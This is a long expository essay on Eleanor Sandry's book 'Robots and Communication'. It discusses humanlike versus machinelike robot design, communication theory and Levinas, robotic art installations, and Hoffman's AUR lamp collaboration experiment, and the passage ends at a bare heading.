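# Eleanor Sandry's Robots and Communication: Robots as Communicative Others

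## The book's question and its case against making robots humanlike

*Robots and Communication* is a 129-page book by the communication scholar Eleanor Sandry. Palgrave Macmillan published it in its Pivot series in March 2015, when Sandry was a lecturer in the Department of Internet Studies at Curtin University in Western Australia. Sandry asks what happens when people and robots communicate, and whether a robot has to resemble a person to communicate well. She thinks it does not, and that a robot's difference from people can be what makes the exchange worthwhile.

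Sandry discusses humanlike, animal-like and machinelike robots. Humanlike robots have a body or face that copies or suggests a person's. Animal-like robots usually resemble pets. Machinelike robots, in her usage, resemble neither people nor animals. The term "non-humanoid" covers both animal-like and machinelike robots.

The book has an introduction, seven chapters in three parts, and a very brief conclusion. Part I, "From Data to Dogs", begins with humanlike robots, real ones and the android officer Data from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, then turns to people and animals in *Chapter 2 Human-Animal Communication*. Sandry concedes there that the detour might seem odd, but she makes it because studies of animals contain some of the most compelling arguments for taking communication without speech seriously. Part II has chapters on robotic blimps in an art installation; on Fish and Bird,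 two robots in the form of wheelchairs; and on AUR, a robotic desk lamp that works with a person on a shared task. Part III discusses the categories of human, animal and machine, and trust and responsibility in teams that include a robot. Sandry is interested in how people come to recognise a robot, often only while the encounter lasts, as another being worth trying to communicate with. She does not argue that robots are moral agents or might become so.

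### Why designers choose human form

The argument for humanlike robots began in fiction. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots were artificial people who could replace factory workers because they had bodies like theirs and understood spoken orders. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave two reasons for the humanlike form in a 1977 essay. He argued that people have built their surroundings to suit a human body of average size, so a machine with such a body can use them unchanged. He also thought people would feel more comfortable with a thinking machine shaped like themselves and befriend it more easily. As Sandry points out, Honda gave much the same reasons for its walking robot ASIMO, which was to operate light switches and door knobs, work at benches and be "people-friendly".

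The first reason is a strong one, because stairs, handles and worktops are everywhere and replacing them to suit a robot would cost a great deal. Sandry replies that neither Čapek nor Asimov was thinking about wheelchair users. A workplace that admits a wheelchair also admits a robot on wheels or tracks. Legs have also been hard to develop. Honda spent most of ASIMO's development, more than a decade, on walking, running and climbing stairs, and amateur videos still showed the robot falling. Sandry's reply works better for floors than for door knobs, and many homes have stairs but no ramp. Still, needing a hand to turn a knob doesn't mean a robot also needs two legs and a head.

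The second reason is ease of first use, and Cynthia Breazeal made an unusually full case for it. She built Kismet, an expressive robotic head, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1990s. In her doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines*, Breazeal (2000) held that people find sociable humanoid robots natural and intuitive to communicate with and to teach. Teaching mattered as much as communication because she wanted a robot that could learn as an infant does, from an adult who plays with it, which adults can do without instructions.

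Breazeal got the idea from an accident with Cog, an earlier and much larger robot at MIT. The group was running Cog's arm and vision system at the same time, with no connection between them, when she started wiggling an eraser in front of it. Cog's eyes followed the eraser, its arm reached and missed, and to an onlooker she and the robot seemed to be playing a game. She concluded that humanlike social play was easier to achieve than she had thought. The story also gives some support to the case against humanlike robots, since it suggests that people will play along with a machine that has very little coordination.

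In *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots*, an article from the same year as the book, Sandry sets aside the "media equation", Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's 1996 argument that people automatically respond to machines in social ways. That argument would apply to a robot of any shape, so it would make the dispute over humanlike robots pointless. Sandry cites an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience study so that participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a robot. All of them went to the top of the scale, whereas some of Milgram's participants had refused to go that far with a human victim. So people do not treat robots simply as they treat each other, and how a robot should look and behave remains an open design question.

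### What counts as successful communication

Sandry takes her framework from Robert Craig, a communication theorist who in 1999 grouped theories of communication into traditions by how they define communication. Five of these traditions are relevant here, and each definition leads to a different test of whether a robot communicates well.

The cybernetic tradition grew out of work by Claude Shannon, Warren Weaver, Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing in the late 1940s and 1950, and treats communication as the processing and exchange of information within a system. It is the clearest case of the transmission view, in which communicating means sending information accurately from one party to another. A robot succeeds when the message received matches the message sent, and anything that interferes is "noise". The semiotic tradition focuses on signs and holds that communicators need a shared language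 or other code, so the robot must also put its message into words and gestures that people can decode. Sandry's 2018 chapter *Aliveness and the Off-switch in Human-Robot Relations* combines the two as "cybernetic-semiotic" theory, because a robot that gives precise information in a human language has to meet both demands. Data would meet them very well, since he reports his findings with unusual exactness and, as Sandry notes, rarely even uses a contraction.

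Honda's ASIMO working as a museum guide is a more modest case. It passes the cybernetic test if visitors receive the right information, and the semiotic test if they can follow its speech and gestures. The sociocultural tradition treats communication as how people produce and reproduce a shared understanding of the world. Because guide is a social role, ASIMO must also behave as visitors think a guide should. Sandry observes that this role reinforces the demand for accuracy, because people expect a guide to give clear and correct information. ASIMO was tried in this job, with only partial success.

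Kismet would look like a failure if accurate transmission were the only standard. It babbled instead of speaking, its face signalled only six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise), and visitors learned nothing about the world from it. Its strength was its effect on people. It craned its neck towards them, and its wide eyes and baby noises drew them in. The sociopsychological tradition studies how a message affects the person who receives it, with persuasion as the usual example, and how that person's existing attitudes and beliefs help or hinder the effect.

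Breazeal made Kismet look and sound like an infant, which led visitors to act as caregivers. Adults exaggerate their tone of voice when they speak to a small child, and this helped Kismet tell praise from scolding and respond as people expected. A fitting response made Kismet seem more like an infant, so people kept exaggerating their tone. This loop is probably the best evidence for the designers' case, because the robot's familiar appearance was part of how it worked. Breazeal also tested whether people with no training could read Kismet's cues and whether Kismet could respond properly to theirs, which was in effect a semiotic test.

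In the phenomenological tradition, communication is the experience of meeting another being who remains different from oneself. A robot could therefore communicate in this sense without conveying precise information, persuading anyone or fitting a familiar role.

### Realistic copies, caricatures and Husserl's "pairing"

Designers of humanlike robots with expressive faces have aimed for either realism or caricature. Among the realists, Hiroshi Ishiguro in Japan built a robot double of himself. David Hanson in the United States made heads of Albert Einstein and the novelist Philip K. Dick, as well as Jules, a face not modeled on a particular person, for the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Hanson wanted robots that "act and react virtually indistinguishably from their human counterparts". The standard example of caricature is Kismet, which has a cartoon face.

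Both kinds of designer assume that communication depends on what the parties have in common, and that having more in common improves it. *The Potential of Otherness in Robotic Art* (Sandry, 2016) traces this assumption through the realistic robots. On this assumption, clear speech with matching facial expressions prevents the noise that unfamiliar behaviour might introduce. A convincing likeness persuades people to treat the machine as a person, or even as Einstein, and so to give it a person's place in social life. Cybernetic, semiotic, sociopsychological and sociocultural theories all support this design, and in each of them communication has a correct outcome that ambiguity can only hinder. The designers therefore have to disguise the fact that the robot is a machine. This took considerable effort at the time. Ishiguro sometimes operated his robotic double remotely, and Jules's speech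 often seemed heavily scripted.

Sandry traces this to the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of how the world appears in first-person experience. Husserl wanted to explain how one person can understand another as a fellow subject while perceiving only a body. He proposed that the other's body resembles one's own, and that this resemblance sets off "pairing", in which a person grasps something unfamiliar by analogy with something familiar. To support the analogy, the other has to keep showing "harmonious behavior", conduct that continues to fit the first impression. Sandry relies here on Briankle Chang, a communication scholar who described Husserl's account as "the very foundation of modern theories of communication".

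A robot such as Kismet fits the account. Its face prompts the pairing, and its stream of suitable expressions sustains it. Designers also have a defence against the common complaint among scientists that anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to things that are not human, is subjective and unsound. If an engineer has built a robot to be humanlike, reading it as humanlike is a reasonable way to understand it.

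### The practical objections

Husserl knew that his account of pairing had a gap, because he never said how similar two bodies must be. Chang gave a deliberately awkward example, asking whether a healthy, white, middle-aged bachelor could recognise a pregnant black teenager with a deformity through pairing. Sandry asks which human a humanlike robot is supposed to resemble. If an engineer builds a white male robot, does that narrow the situations in which it can communicate, or will any human shape do? She leaves this open, but people found Kismet humanlike enough even though they could not easily class it as white, or as male or female. The objection therefore counts mainly against realistic copies, which can hardly avoid having an apparent age, sex and skin colour. Kismet's success also suggests that pairing can occur with far less resemblance than Hanson and Ishiguro worked to provide.

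A robot that is too humanlike may even put people off. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori predicted that people would find robots more familiar as they became more humanlike, up to a point where the robot would suddenly strike them as a kind of zombie. On a graph of familiarity against human likeness, this drop forms a dip called the "uncanny valley", after which familiarity rises again as robots approach full human likeness. Sandry remarked in 2015 that the robots which had most clearly crossed the valley, including Data, were fictional. Hanson disagrees that the valley is a lasting obstacle, and argues that a robot at any level of realism can engage people if its designer gets the aesthetics right. In *The Human-Robot Relationship*, an episode of Curtin University's podcast The Future Of, Sandry said the question was still open, though people with very realistic heads beside them on a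 desk do seem to find them creepy, usually once the heads start to move.

A less dramatic problem is disappointment. Kirsten Dautenhahn, a robotics researcher whose early work favoured encouraging anthropomorphism, later warned that very humanlike robots lead people to expect more than the machines can do. She suggested using a few simplified human features, or no human form at all. Sandry added on the podcast that people who expect a humanlike partner and get something less may stop interacting with it. That is plausible, but the article bases the argument on Dautenhahn's judgement, not on a count of people who gave up. Technical progress would also weaken this objection more than the others, because it depends on the limits of what robots can do.

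Sandry's main objection would apply even to a perfect imitation of a person. A designer who sets out to reproduce a person gives up the chance to build a machine that senses the world in other ways and communicates about it differently. This seems too strong as a claim about engineering, since Honda could put a heat sensor behind ASIMO's visor. It is more convincing as a claim about teamwork, where the benefit of adding a robot lies in combining human abilities with very different ones, and where human colleagues have to remember what the robot can do. Sandry describes an episode of *Star Trek* in which Commander Riker forgets that Data is not like him and struggles several times with a jammed door before letting Data, who is far stronger, open it with ease.

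Sandry raises two further problems with humanlike design. Designing for humanlike conversation generally means designing for speech, which she points out excludes people who are nonverbal and works badly for those without clear intonation or an American accent, although these people may need the technology most. Hanson and Breazeal also tried to give each robot one obvious interpretation, so that people would know how to behave around it. Sandry grants that this might make sense for a companion over a short period, but suggests that a robot whose form and behaviour people can interpret in several ways might hold their interest better over a longer one. Testing this would require a long study of people living with both kinds of robot.

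### Several theories at once

Besides these practical points, Sandry raises an ethical objection to valuing commonality, which she takes from scholars who follow the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. She still keeps all the theories that support humanlike design. She says she took seriously Craig's statement that all communication theories are relevant to one another once they address practical life, where "communication" is already a rich term. Each tradition brings out different aspects of an encounter, and the traditions sometimes support one another and sometimes conflict in their basic assumptions.

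In her conclusion, Sandry draws on the British philosopher Mary Midgley, who compared theories to maps. Midgley wrote in *Science and Poetry* (2002) that different maps answer different kinds of question, and that having several is still rational and does not end in chaos. Sandry uses this comparison to explain how several theories can help someone understand a situation without having to value one over another. For example, cybernetic theory can show how little information passed between the robot Kismet and a visitor, but it takes sociocultural theory to explain why the visitor talked to the robot as if to a baby.

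Sandry's refusal to rank fits a little awkwardly with the rest of her argument, because she plainly prefers some robots to others and draws on the phenomenological tradition to doubt what the other four have in common. Perhaps the fairest reading is that she ranks designs for particular purposes but not theories. An engineer can learn from cybernetic, semiotic, sociopsychological and sociocultural theory how to make a robot more familiar, but to ask whether familiarity is the right aim, the engineer needs a theory in which difference is more than an obstacle.

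## Meeting a robot as an other: Levinas and the art installations

The ethical objection to valuing commonality began as an argument about people. In *Speaking into the Air* (1999), the communication scholar John Durham Peters criticised theories in which communication succeeds by making the other person's mind match one's own. He called this the "reduplication of the self". Amit Pinchevski, in *By Way of Interruption* (2005), called a similar ambition the "elimination of difference" and regarded it as a kind of violence. If a newcomer to a country explains a custom, for example, the listener might keep interpreting it as a version of something familiar until nothing about it seems strange. The listener may think the conversation went well, but has missed anything new the newcomer had to say.

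Sandry (2012) took up this argument in *Dancing around the subject with robots*, three years before the book. She sided with Peters and Pinchevski, who want theorists to favour exchanges in which both parties keep their differences and value them.

### Levinas's face to face

Peters and Pinchevski both drew on Levinas, who extended and criticised Husserl's phenomenology. Husserl's "pairing" relies on analogy with oneself, but Levinas held that something in the other always escapes such comparisons, and he built his account of communication around what escapes.

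Levinas called the meeting of self and other "the face to face". It brings the two into proximity while a distance remains between them, though neither word refers mainly to physical position. Proximity means paying close attention to the other and being open to a call for a response. Distance is the difference between self and other that attention can't remove. A nurse who washes a patient while thinking about the end of her shift is physically close to him but not in proximity. Even if she attends to him, she won't know what it is like to be him. As Sandry explains in her 2015 article, Levinas saw this distance as the reason communication happens.

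The term "face" is just as easy to misread. Levinas defined it as the way the other presents himself, and he thought that studying someone's features turns them into an object. The best way to meet someone, he said, is not even to notice the colour of their eyes. A hand or the curve of a shoulder can express as much as a face, so a robot without eyes or a mouth is not ruled out as an other from the start.

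Craig's phenomenological tradition also includes the dialogic thought of Martin Buber and Hans-Georg Gadamer, but they seem to play little part in Sandry's argument, and neither is in the reference list of her 2015 article or her 2016 chapter. Buber's *I and Thou* (1923) contrasts using something as an object with addressing it as a "Thou". He thought a person could relate even to a tree in the second way, which makes him more generous to non-humans than Levinas. But Buber stressed mutuality, and Gadamer, in *Truth and Method* (1960), described understanding as a "fusion of horizons" in which two outlooks merge into a wider one. Levinas required neither mutuality nor fusion, which probably makes his account easier to extend to a machine that gives little back.

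### From a dog to a robot

Levinas himself limited the encounter to human beings. The case that troubled his readers most was Bobby, a dog he knew while he was a prisoner of war in Nazi Germany. Bobby greeted the prisoners as people when their captors did not, and Levinas wrote about him with affection but would not grant him a face in the full sense. David Clark, in a 1997 essay on Levinas and animals, thought this was inconsistent. He asked what language is if a wagging tail is not language, and what ethics is if it does not include the ability to greet one another. Jacques Derrida also argued that an animal can look at a person and address them from an origin entirely its own.

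The philosopher Diehm also pointed out in 2000 that Levinas insists on a human other, even though his theory "does not require of the ethical relation an other who can reciprocate". A dog that cannot argue or keep a promise may still qualify as an other. In *Chapter 3 Encountering Otherness*, a post on her blog Zigzaggery, Sandry says she takes the idea further than Clark did. If a face need not be physical, use words or belong to someone who can reciprocate, then a robot may reveal one through movement, sound or light. Sandry and Willson (2014) acknowledge in *Interruptions* that applying the face to non-human things would have been alien to Levinas.

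The step from dog to robot is the weakest. A dog is hungry whether or not anyone notices, and it can suffer. Diehm's point removes the need for the other to reciprocate, but it does not show that there is anyone to respond to. Clark could say that Levinas had overlooked something about Bobby, but it is harder to say that about a machine whose builders know what makes it move.

Sandry avoids much of this difficulty by concentrating on the human side. A person decides to respond to the other's call and to respect its difference, and can do both with a machine, whatever is going on inside it. But this seems to exclude very little from being an other. Sandry and Willson apply the same idea to Facebook in 2011, when a user who clicked on something a friend had shared might get a box asking permission for an app to monitor and share their own activity. They argue that for some users the software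 then stopped being background and became an untrusted other. This describes the users' surprise well enough, but a permission box is very different from what Levinas meant by an other. Sandry and Willson do distinguish people from technology, and they decline to use theories that treat the two as equivalent because most people don't experience them that way.

### Who loses if robots resemble people?

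In a 2015 article, Sandry keeps Levinas's account of communication but sets aside the ethics of his encounter. This fits Sandry's refusal to argue that robots are moral agents, beings that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. The charge of "violence" against the other depends on a separate question, whether a robot could be wronged, which the philosopher David Gunkel has pursued partly through Levinas.

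Making a robot humanlike does not seem to wrong the robot by suppressing its difference. A listener who explains away a newcomer's custom wrongs a person who already had that custom, but an engineer who gives a robot a human face suppresses nothing, because there was no earlier robot with a nature of its own. It is also unclear how much of Levinas's account remains once the ethics is removed. For him, the call of the face was first an ethical demand, whereas a robot's call might do no more than attract attention.

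In her 2016 chapter, Sandry grants that violence against robots may seem a lesser worry. She replies that people lose out when designers keep building humanlike robots, because they get fewer chances to learn what communicating with an unfamiliar kind of machine could be like. This argument is easier to defend than the original objection, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It gives designers a reason to build other kinds of robot as well, and it counts against humanlike robots only to the extent that they displace the other kinds.

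Some of the ethical argument might still hold indirectly. Sandry ends her 2012 article by suggesting that a theory developed from robots could support ethical communication between all kinds of selves and others. Perhaps someone who has learned to be patient with a strange machine will be more patient with a strange person. This is a psychological claim, and it would need evidence of how people behave after leaving the robot.

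### Feeding the blimps

The book's first extended example of such an encounter is a flock of robotic blimps, the Autonomous Light Air Vessels (ALAVs), which Jed Berk and Nikhil Mitter made while students at Art Center College of Design in California. *Autonomous light air vessels (ALAVs)* (Berk and Mitter, 2006) describes how they planned for a blimp with a person, among other blimps and alone, and used flocking to convey unpredictability.

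The first version had three blimps, called Bubba, Flipper and Habib. According to We Make Money Not Art's *Autonomous Light-Air Vessels*, each had small lights that glowed blue when it was "hungry" and red when it was full. A visitor could feed a blimp by holding out a plantlike object, which vibrated if the feeding worked. The blimp then "digested" and drifted on. If one strayed too far for too long, the flock called to it with an animal-like chirp. The blimps also nudged people. Near Future Laboratory's *Alavs Flocking Blimp Whales at Art Center College of Design* (2005) compares the blimps to whales because of their hunger call, which came from a mobile phone's vibrator fixed to the helium-filled skin. Each blimp sounded slightly different.

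The ALAVs suit Sandry's purpose because they call for a response from visitors without sharing a language with them. A visitor watches the blimps respond to one another, and then one floats over, glows blue and bellows. The visitor can ignore it or pick up the feeder, and the blimp is no less strange afterwards. In *Encountering Otherness*, the book's third chapter, Sandry (2015) uses the ALAVs to theorise this first moment of contact, in which self and other come into proximity and keep their differences. Her post on the chapter quotes Levinas's description of communication as an "adventure" that involves uncertainty, and says it fits the blimps fairly easily.

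But the blimps also relied on what was familiar to visitors, who knew what to do because they already understood hunger. The lights were a code with a correct reading, consistent with a semiotic view of communication, and the robots had names. We Make Money Not Art likened the blimps to semi-domesticated animals, and Sandry cites a video about the first version in which people compared them to aliens from science fiction. The ALAVs are therefore good evidence that a robot can draw people into an exchange without looking human, but weaker evidence that its otherness makes the exchange work, because the artists had given the blimps hunger to make up for the lack of a face.

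Later versions could do more. For an exhibition in Seoul in December 2006, Near Future Laboratory's *ALAVs 2.0* (2006) said that visitors would be able to phone the blimps and change their behaviour through conversation. The Beall Center for Art and Technology in California exhibited seven blimps the following April. New University's *Feeding and Talking to Helium-Filled Blimps* (2007) reported that each had its own personality, and that they would flock, hide, eat or dance depending on how others responded. Make's *Escape of the Blubber Bots* (2007) described a "happiness factor", a set of linked variables that controlled the flock's altitude, sounds and lights. Sandry discusses two versions of the installation. Adding speech gave visitors a familiar way to interact with the blimps, though it arguably made them stranger than blimps that chirped.

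A much simpler robot would probably have been enough. Berk also designed the Blubber Bot, a simple kit blimp that flew towards the brightest light, turned round when it bumped into something, and whirled and sang when it detected a phone signal. Make's writer joked that these blimps kept trying to escape, after one drifted out of the front door of an exhibition and nobody saw it again.

### Fish and Bird

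In the book's fourth chapter, *Stories and Dances*, Sandry (2015) turns from the first moment of contact to what follows. Her example is Fish and Bird, a pair of robots that look like wheelchairs. The media artist Velonaki began developing them in 2003 with roboticists at the Australian Centre for Field Robotics in Sydney. In their backstory, as summarised in Scanlines' *Fish-Bird Circle B*, Fish and Bird fall in love but cannot be together because of "technical" difficulties.

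The two robots move around each other and print short notes on miniature thermal printers, each in its own handwriting. The notes fall to the floor and pile up during the day into a disordered record of the affair. Sensors track the movements of robots and visitors. When someone walks in, the robots break off and turn to face them. Bird usually approaches first, while Fish tends to hang back and come closer gradually. The robots have no eyes, but a wheelchair has an obvious front, and the visitor ends up standing where their two "gazes" meet. Sandry suggests this may strengthen the feeling of being watched. The team chose wheelchairs partly because an empty one hints at a person who is either present or missing.

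Velonaki describes the interaction between a visitor and the robots Fish and Bird as a dialogue in body language. Sandry thinks this is only partly right, because people in a dialogue usually take turns, and an observer could write down who said what and in which order. Fish, Bird and the visitor all move at once, each adjusting to the others as they go. Two people trying to pass each other in a narrow corridor do much the same thing, and it would be hard to say which of them sent the first message.

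Sandry analyses this kind of exchange using the dynamic systems view of Alan Fogel, a developmental psychologist. Fogel wrote of "co-regulation", which arises within a continuous process of communication rather than from an exchange of separate signals. On his account, information is "created in the process of communication", so nobody holds it beforehand. The cybernetic test therefore has almost nothing to measure, because there was no message that the visitor was supposed to receive. Even the printed notes are fragments and often cryptic. The dynamic view describes the interaction as it unfolds between the participants, but it offers little guidance for programming a robotic wheelchair, whose software must still take readings and issue commands.

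The idea of a dance comes from Donna Haraway, a scholar of science and of relations between people and animals, who wrote that embodied communication between animals "is more like a dance than a word". In another post on the blog, *Chapter 4 Stories and Dances*, Sandry also quotes her on a "dance of relating" in which the partners become who they are while bringing their separate histories. This connects the backstory to the movement. Someone who has read about the love affair might take Fish's hesitation for heartbreak, while someone who hasn't might think of a nervous animal.

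This is in some tension with Levinas, because if meaning belongs to the dance as a whole, the account could easily overlook the distance between the dancers. Sandry deals with this through the French writer Maurice Blanchot, who reworked Levinas's ideas in *The Infinite Conversation*. Sandry and Willson distinguish two kinds of interruption in Blanchot. The first, interruption in saying, happens when a conversation passes from one speaker to another or when somebody cuts in. The second is an "interruption of being", Blanchot's phrase for a strangeness between self and other that stops either from absorbing or merging with the other. He thought "distance" was too weak a word for this.

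Sandry finds both kinds of interruption in meetings with Fish and Bird. A visitor who walks in on the robots' dance plainly interrupts it. The interruption of being is harder to identify, but it might be the moment when a visitor realises that the two robotic wheelchairs have noticed them. This is a fair description of a peculiar experience, but a visitor may not still feel it after twenty minutes, once the robots' habits have become familiar.

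### What the visitors can tell us

People who saw Fish and Bird told Velonaki and her colleague David Rye that they were attracted by the robots' behaviour, not their appearance. This supports Sandry's case against designers who think a social robot needs a human face. It doesn't establish that difference is an advantage, since a humanlike robot that moved in the same way might have attracted people just as well. Nobody tested this by giving the same movements to robots of different shapes, and the evidence for all these installations comes mostly from artists' accounts, visitors' reports and videos. When Sandry went to see Fish and Bird in Sydney during her thesis research, they were out of action. She examined them closely, talked to Velonaki and two of the roboticists, and learned that the only training exhibition staff needed was in how to catch the robots.

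Petit Mal, which Sandry added in her 2016 chapter, is an even better test of how strange a robot can remain. Simon Penny first showed this wheeled robot in public in 1995. He wanted it to seem sentient with as few parts and as little code as possible, and to behave like neither a person nor an animal. It has something like a neck and head, which bob as it rolls, and it turns to follow people. Visitors step from side to side to see whether it will keep facing them, which adds moments of turn-taking to the continuous interaction. When someone comes close it backs away, and Sandry reads this as caution and politeness, though a robot that was only avoiding a collision might do the same.

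Penny found that visitors interpreted the robot through their own past experience and gave it various motives, even though he had tried not to make it resemble a person or an animal. Sandry accepts this but maintains that the robots' odd form and unexpected behaviour keep reminding people that they are dealing with something else, so they go on questioning their first impressions. She may well be right, but Penny's observation shows only that people project their experience onto the robot. Her claim that the robots keep reminding people of their difference would need its own evidence.

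Louis-Philippe Demers's installation *Area V5* is more direct evidence against the assumption that people avoid what they find uncanny. It is a wall of artificial skulls with a hundred moving eyes that follow visitors, and it is meant to be unsettling. Demers reported that people played with it anyway, trying to make the eyes follow them, and forgot how it looked. They had come to a gallery, though, where strangeness is part of the attraction and they could leave whenever they liked. Sandry acknowledges that artists do not aim for completely predictable and reliable machines, and that the practical usefulness of such robots may be in doubt. Visitors lose nothing if they misread Petit Mal, but someone who has to finish a job with a robot needs to know what it is about to do.

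## Working with machinelike robots: dogs, a desk lamp and bomb disposal

People already do skilled work with partners they only partly understand, and Sandry uses dogs as her model for this. In *Human-Animal Communication* (Sandry, 2015), the book's second chapter, she describes how people and dogs combine their different skills to do things neither could do alone. One example is agility, a sport in which a handler runs beside a dog and directs it over jumps and through tunnels. The handler knows the order of the obstacles and the dog doesn't, but only the dog can clear them at speed. They can't stop to discuss the course, so each has to read small signs from the other, such as a turn of the shoulders, while both are moving.

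In the fifth chapter, *Collaboration and Trust* (Sandry, 2015), Sandry returns to these teams and treats AUR, the robotic desk lamp, as a "companion species". This is Haraway's term for kinds of being that live and work together and shape one another. In a post on the chapter, Sandry quotes Haraway's view that what matters among companion species is communication "across irreducible difference", and that "Respect is the name of the game". For example, a handler can learn when a dog is about to hesitate in front of a tunnel without ever knowing what the tunnel is like for the dog.

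Comparing AUR, the desk lamp, to a dog is a stretch in some ways. A dog can get bored or refuse to jump, and dogs and people have lived together for thousands of years. Sandry admits that AUR follows instructions as if it respected them, but can't exactly be said to respect the person. Any respect in this team therefore goes one way. But a person and a lamp can divide up a job and respond to each other's movements, and AUR's designer measured how well they did so.

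### Hoffman's experiment with AUR

Guy Hoffman built AUR at MIT, where Breazeal supervised his doctorate. In his thesis, *Ensemble* (Hoffman, 2007), he set out to give robots the "fluency" of well-rehearsed partners, who no longer stop and wait for each other. AUR has a jointed arm and a lampshade head that can shine red, green or blue light. It tracked a glove on the person's right hand and recognised a few spoken commands, such as "come here" and "blue".

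Each participant stood among three boards. Every board had four small doors, and each door hid the name of a colour. A sheet listed which door to open at each step, and the lamp then had to shine the right colour on that board. Participants repeated a sequence of eight steps ten times, as fast as they could, and then did the same with a second sequence.

AUR had two modes. In reactive mode it waited for each gesture and command. In fluency mode the software also learned the order of the steps and estimated which board would probably come next. It added this estimate to the sensor readings, so the lamp could start moving on weaker evidence. At first the lamp moved only when a hand came within about 20 cm of a board. After eight consistent attempts, 60 cm was close enough if the software had predicted that board. When the colour at a board was always the same, the lamp also learned to show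 it without a command.

Hoffman recruited 38 people, but a hardware failure on the last day left him with 33. Fifteen worked with the reactive lamp and 18 with the fluent one, and he told neither group whether the lamp would adapt to them. The table gives average results from Hoffman and from a later journal article, *Effects of anticipatory perceptual simulation on practiced human-robot tasks* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2009). The last five rows are participants' ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

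| Measure | Reactive mode | Fluency mode | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time for the task | 23.4 minutes | 19.9 minutes | Yes |
| Share of time the person's hand was idle | 46% | 36% | Yes |
| Fluency of the team | 4.98 | 5.93 | Yes |
| Robot's contribution | 2.85 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Robot adapted to the person | 3.47 | 5.94 | Yes |
| Trust in the robot | 4.90 | 5.42 | No |
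| Bond with the robot | 4.17 | 4.37 | No |

The fluent lamp made the teams faster, and the gap grew with practice. By the end of a round, people with the fluent lamp needed just over 40 seconds for a sequence, while those with the reactive lamp still needed more than 60. Hoffman also asked participants whether the robot was more of a tool or a teammate. Among those who chose one or the other, eight of 12 in the fluency group said "teammate", compared with four of 11 in the reactive group, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

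Sandry argues that people working with AUR came to trust and respect it, and some of their comments support her. One participant described going from tenderness to amusement, and then to respect and trust, because the lamp had the better memory. The ratings fit her argument less well, since they do not show that people trusted the fluent lamp more than the reactive one, although with only 33 people the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Hoffman and Breazeal suspect that people expect so little of robots that even the reactive lamp impressed them. In an early post on Zigzaggery, Sandry thought that AUR's form had lowered expectations further, and was disappointed that this had skewed the results. But the lowered expectations arguably help her case, since Dautenhahn complained that people expect too much of humanlike robots.

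Respect for the lamp also seems to have made people more critical of themselves. A judge who didn't know which group had written which comments classed 30% of the fluency group's comments as self-deprecating, compared with 4% of the reactive group's. People worried about slowing the lamp down, and one wrote, "I am obsolete". Hoffman and Breazeal suggest that people may need to feel more accomplished than the robot they work with. If so, an engineer who wants people to respect a robot's abilities also has to make sure they don't lose confidence in themselves.

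Hoffman compared AUR with itself in two modes and never with a humanlike robot doing the same job, so we can't tell whether looking like a lamp helped. Sandry says in her post on the chapter that the partnership can work only because the person and the lamp are different. That is true of this task, but Hoffman designed it so that some parts needed the person and others needed the robot. A humanlike robot holding a coloured torch could have done the lamp's part.

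A small pilot in Hoffman's thesis suggests that the benefit of anticipation doesn't depend on a robot's form. Hoffman first tried a simpler version of the software on Leonardo, an expressive humanoid robot, in a clapping game. At first Leonardo raised its hand only after its human partner had finished moving, but six repetitions later it began soon after the person did. This fits Sandry's remark on Zigzaggery that the way a robot moves matters at least as much as its form. That counts against the designers who insist on a human shape, but it doesn't favour a machinelike one.

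### The double-take

Sandry's most interesting example from the experiment is a small movement AUR makes when someone mistakenly directs it towards the wrong board. The lamp first turns the way it has learned is correct, then turns back towards the person as if to question the instruction. The person sees this, pauses and sends the lamp to the right board.

In Hoffman's plainer account, when a person moved the wrong way, the lamp often moved briefly in the correct direction and then followed the person's command. The lamp's expectation had set it moving before the person's hand came near any board, and the sensor readings then overrode that expectation. Hoffman and Breazeal call this "a 'double-take' of sorts", but in their description of the software, the lamp's first movement counts as the error. They don't report how often the double-take led someone to notice a mistake.

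Sandry uses cybernetic theory to analyse the lamp's reactive mode, in which a person sends a command and the lamp confirms it by carrying it out. In these terms the double-take is noise, because it delays the lamp's response. A cybernetic theorist could also call it feedback, because it shows the person that the instruction doesn't match the learned sequence. But nobody designed it as a message, so the person has to work out what it means.

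Sandry says that, in sociopsychological terms, the lamp persuades the person that it is intelligent and knows best. Participants did rate the fluent lamp as more intelligent (5.33 compared with 4.20). But a hesitation could make someone check the sheet without persuading them of anything, just as a driver may look at a map when the satnav falters and still think the satnav is stupid.

In the phenomenological reading, the person recognises the lamp, AUR, as an other with its own knowledge, and takes seriously the possibility that this knowledge is better than theirs. This explains why someone might reconsider a command instead of repeating it. But a human colleague who had memorised the sequence could have hesitated in the same way, so the example is better evidence for having a second memory in the team than for having a radically different one.

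Sandry's last reading starts from the dynamic systems view. After enough practice, the person and the lamp move in an overlapping flow, and the double-take is noticeable because it breaks that flow. Sandry argues that such breaks may be just as informative as the smooth interaction roboticists usually want. This is probably the most useful of the four readings for an engineer, because it gives a reason not to remove every hesitation. Hoffman and Breazeal had a related worry, that a robot with strong expectations might stop responding to what its sensors detect, so they required some confirmation from the sensors before any movement.

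### Tempered anthropomorphism

Hoffman made AUR look like an ordinary lamp to discourage people from seeing it as a person or an animal, but some did anyway. One said they and the lamp had become "good friends" and "high-fived mentally" at the end. Another thought of it as "possibly an animal" and suspected this was because the commands were as short as those people give to animals. This fits Sandry's comparison with dogs rather well.

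Sandry thinks such responses are unavoidable and useful. In her 2015 article she calls them "tempered" anthropomorphism, or tempered zoomorphism when the comparison is with an animal. The robot seems familiar enough for people to find meaning in its movements, while its form and abilities keep reminding them that it is a machine. Similarly, people may name a car and plead with it to start, but still sell it later.

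This is a sensible answer to scientists who treat all anthropomorphism as a mistake. It is uncertain how much of the tempering comes from the robot's form, because people who talked to Kismet also knew that it was a machine. Looking like a lamp also doesn't always prevent strong feelings, since one participant in Hoffman's fluency group was uneasy about how quickly they had grown affectionate towards AUR.

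### Sgt. Talon

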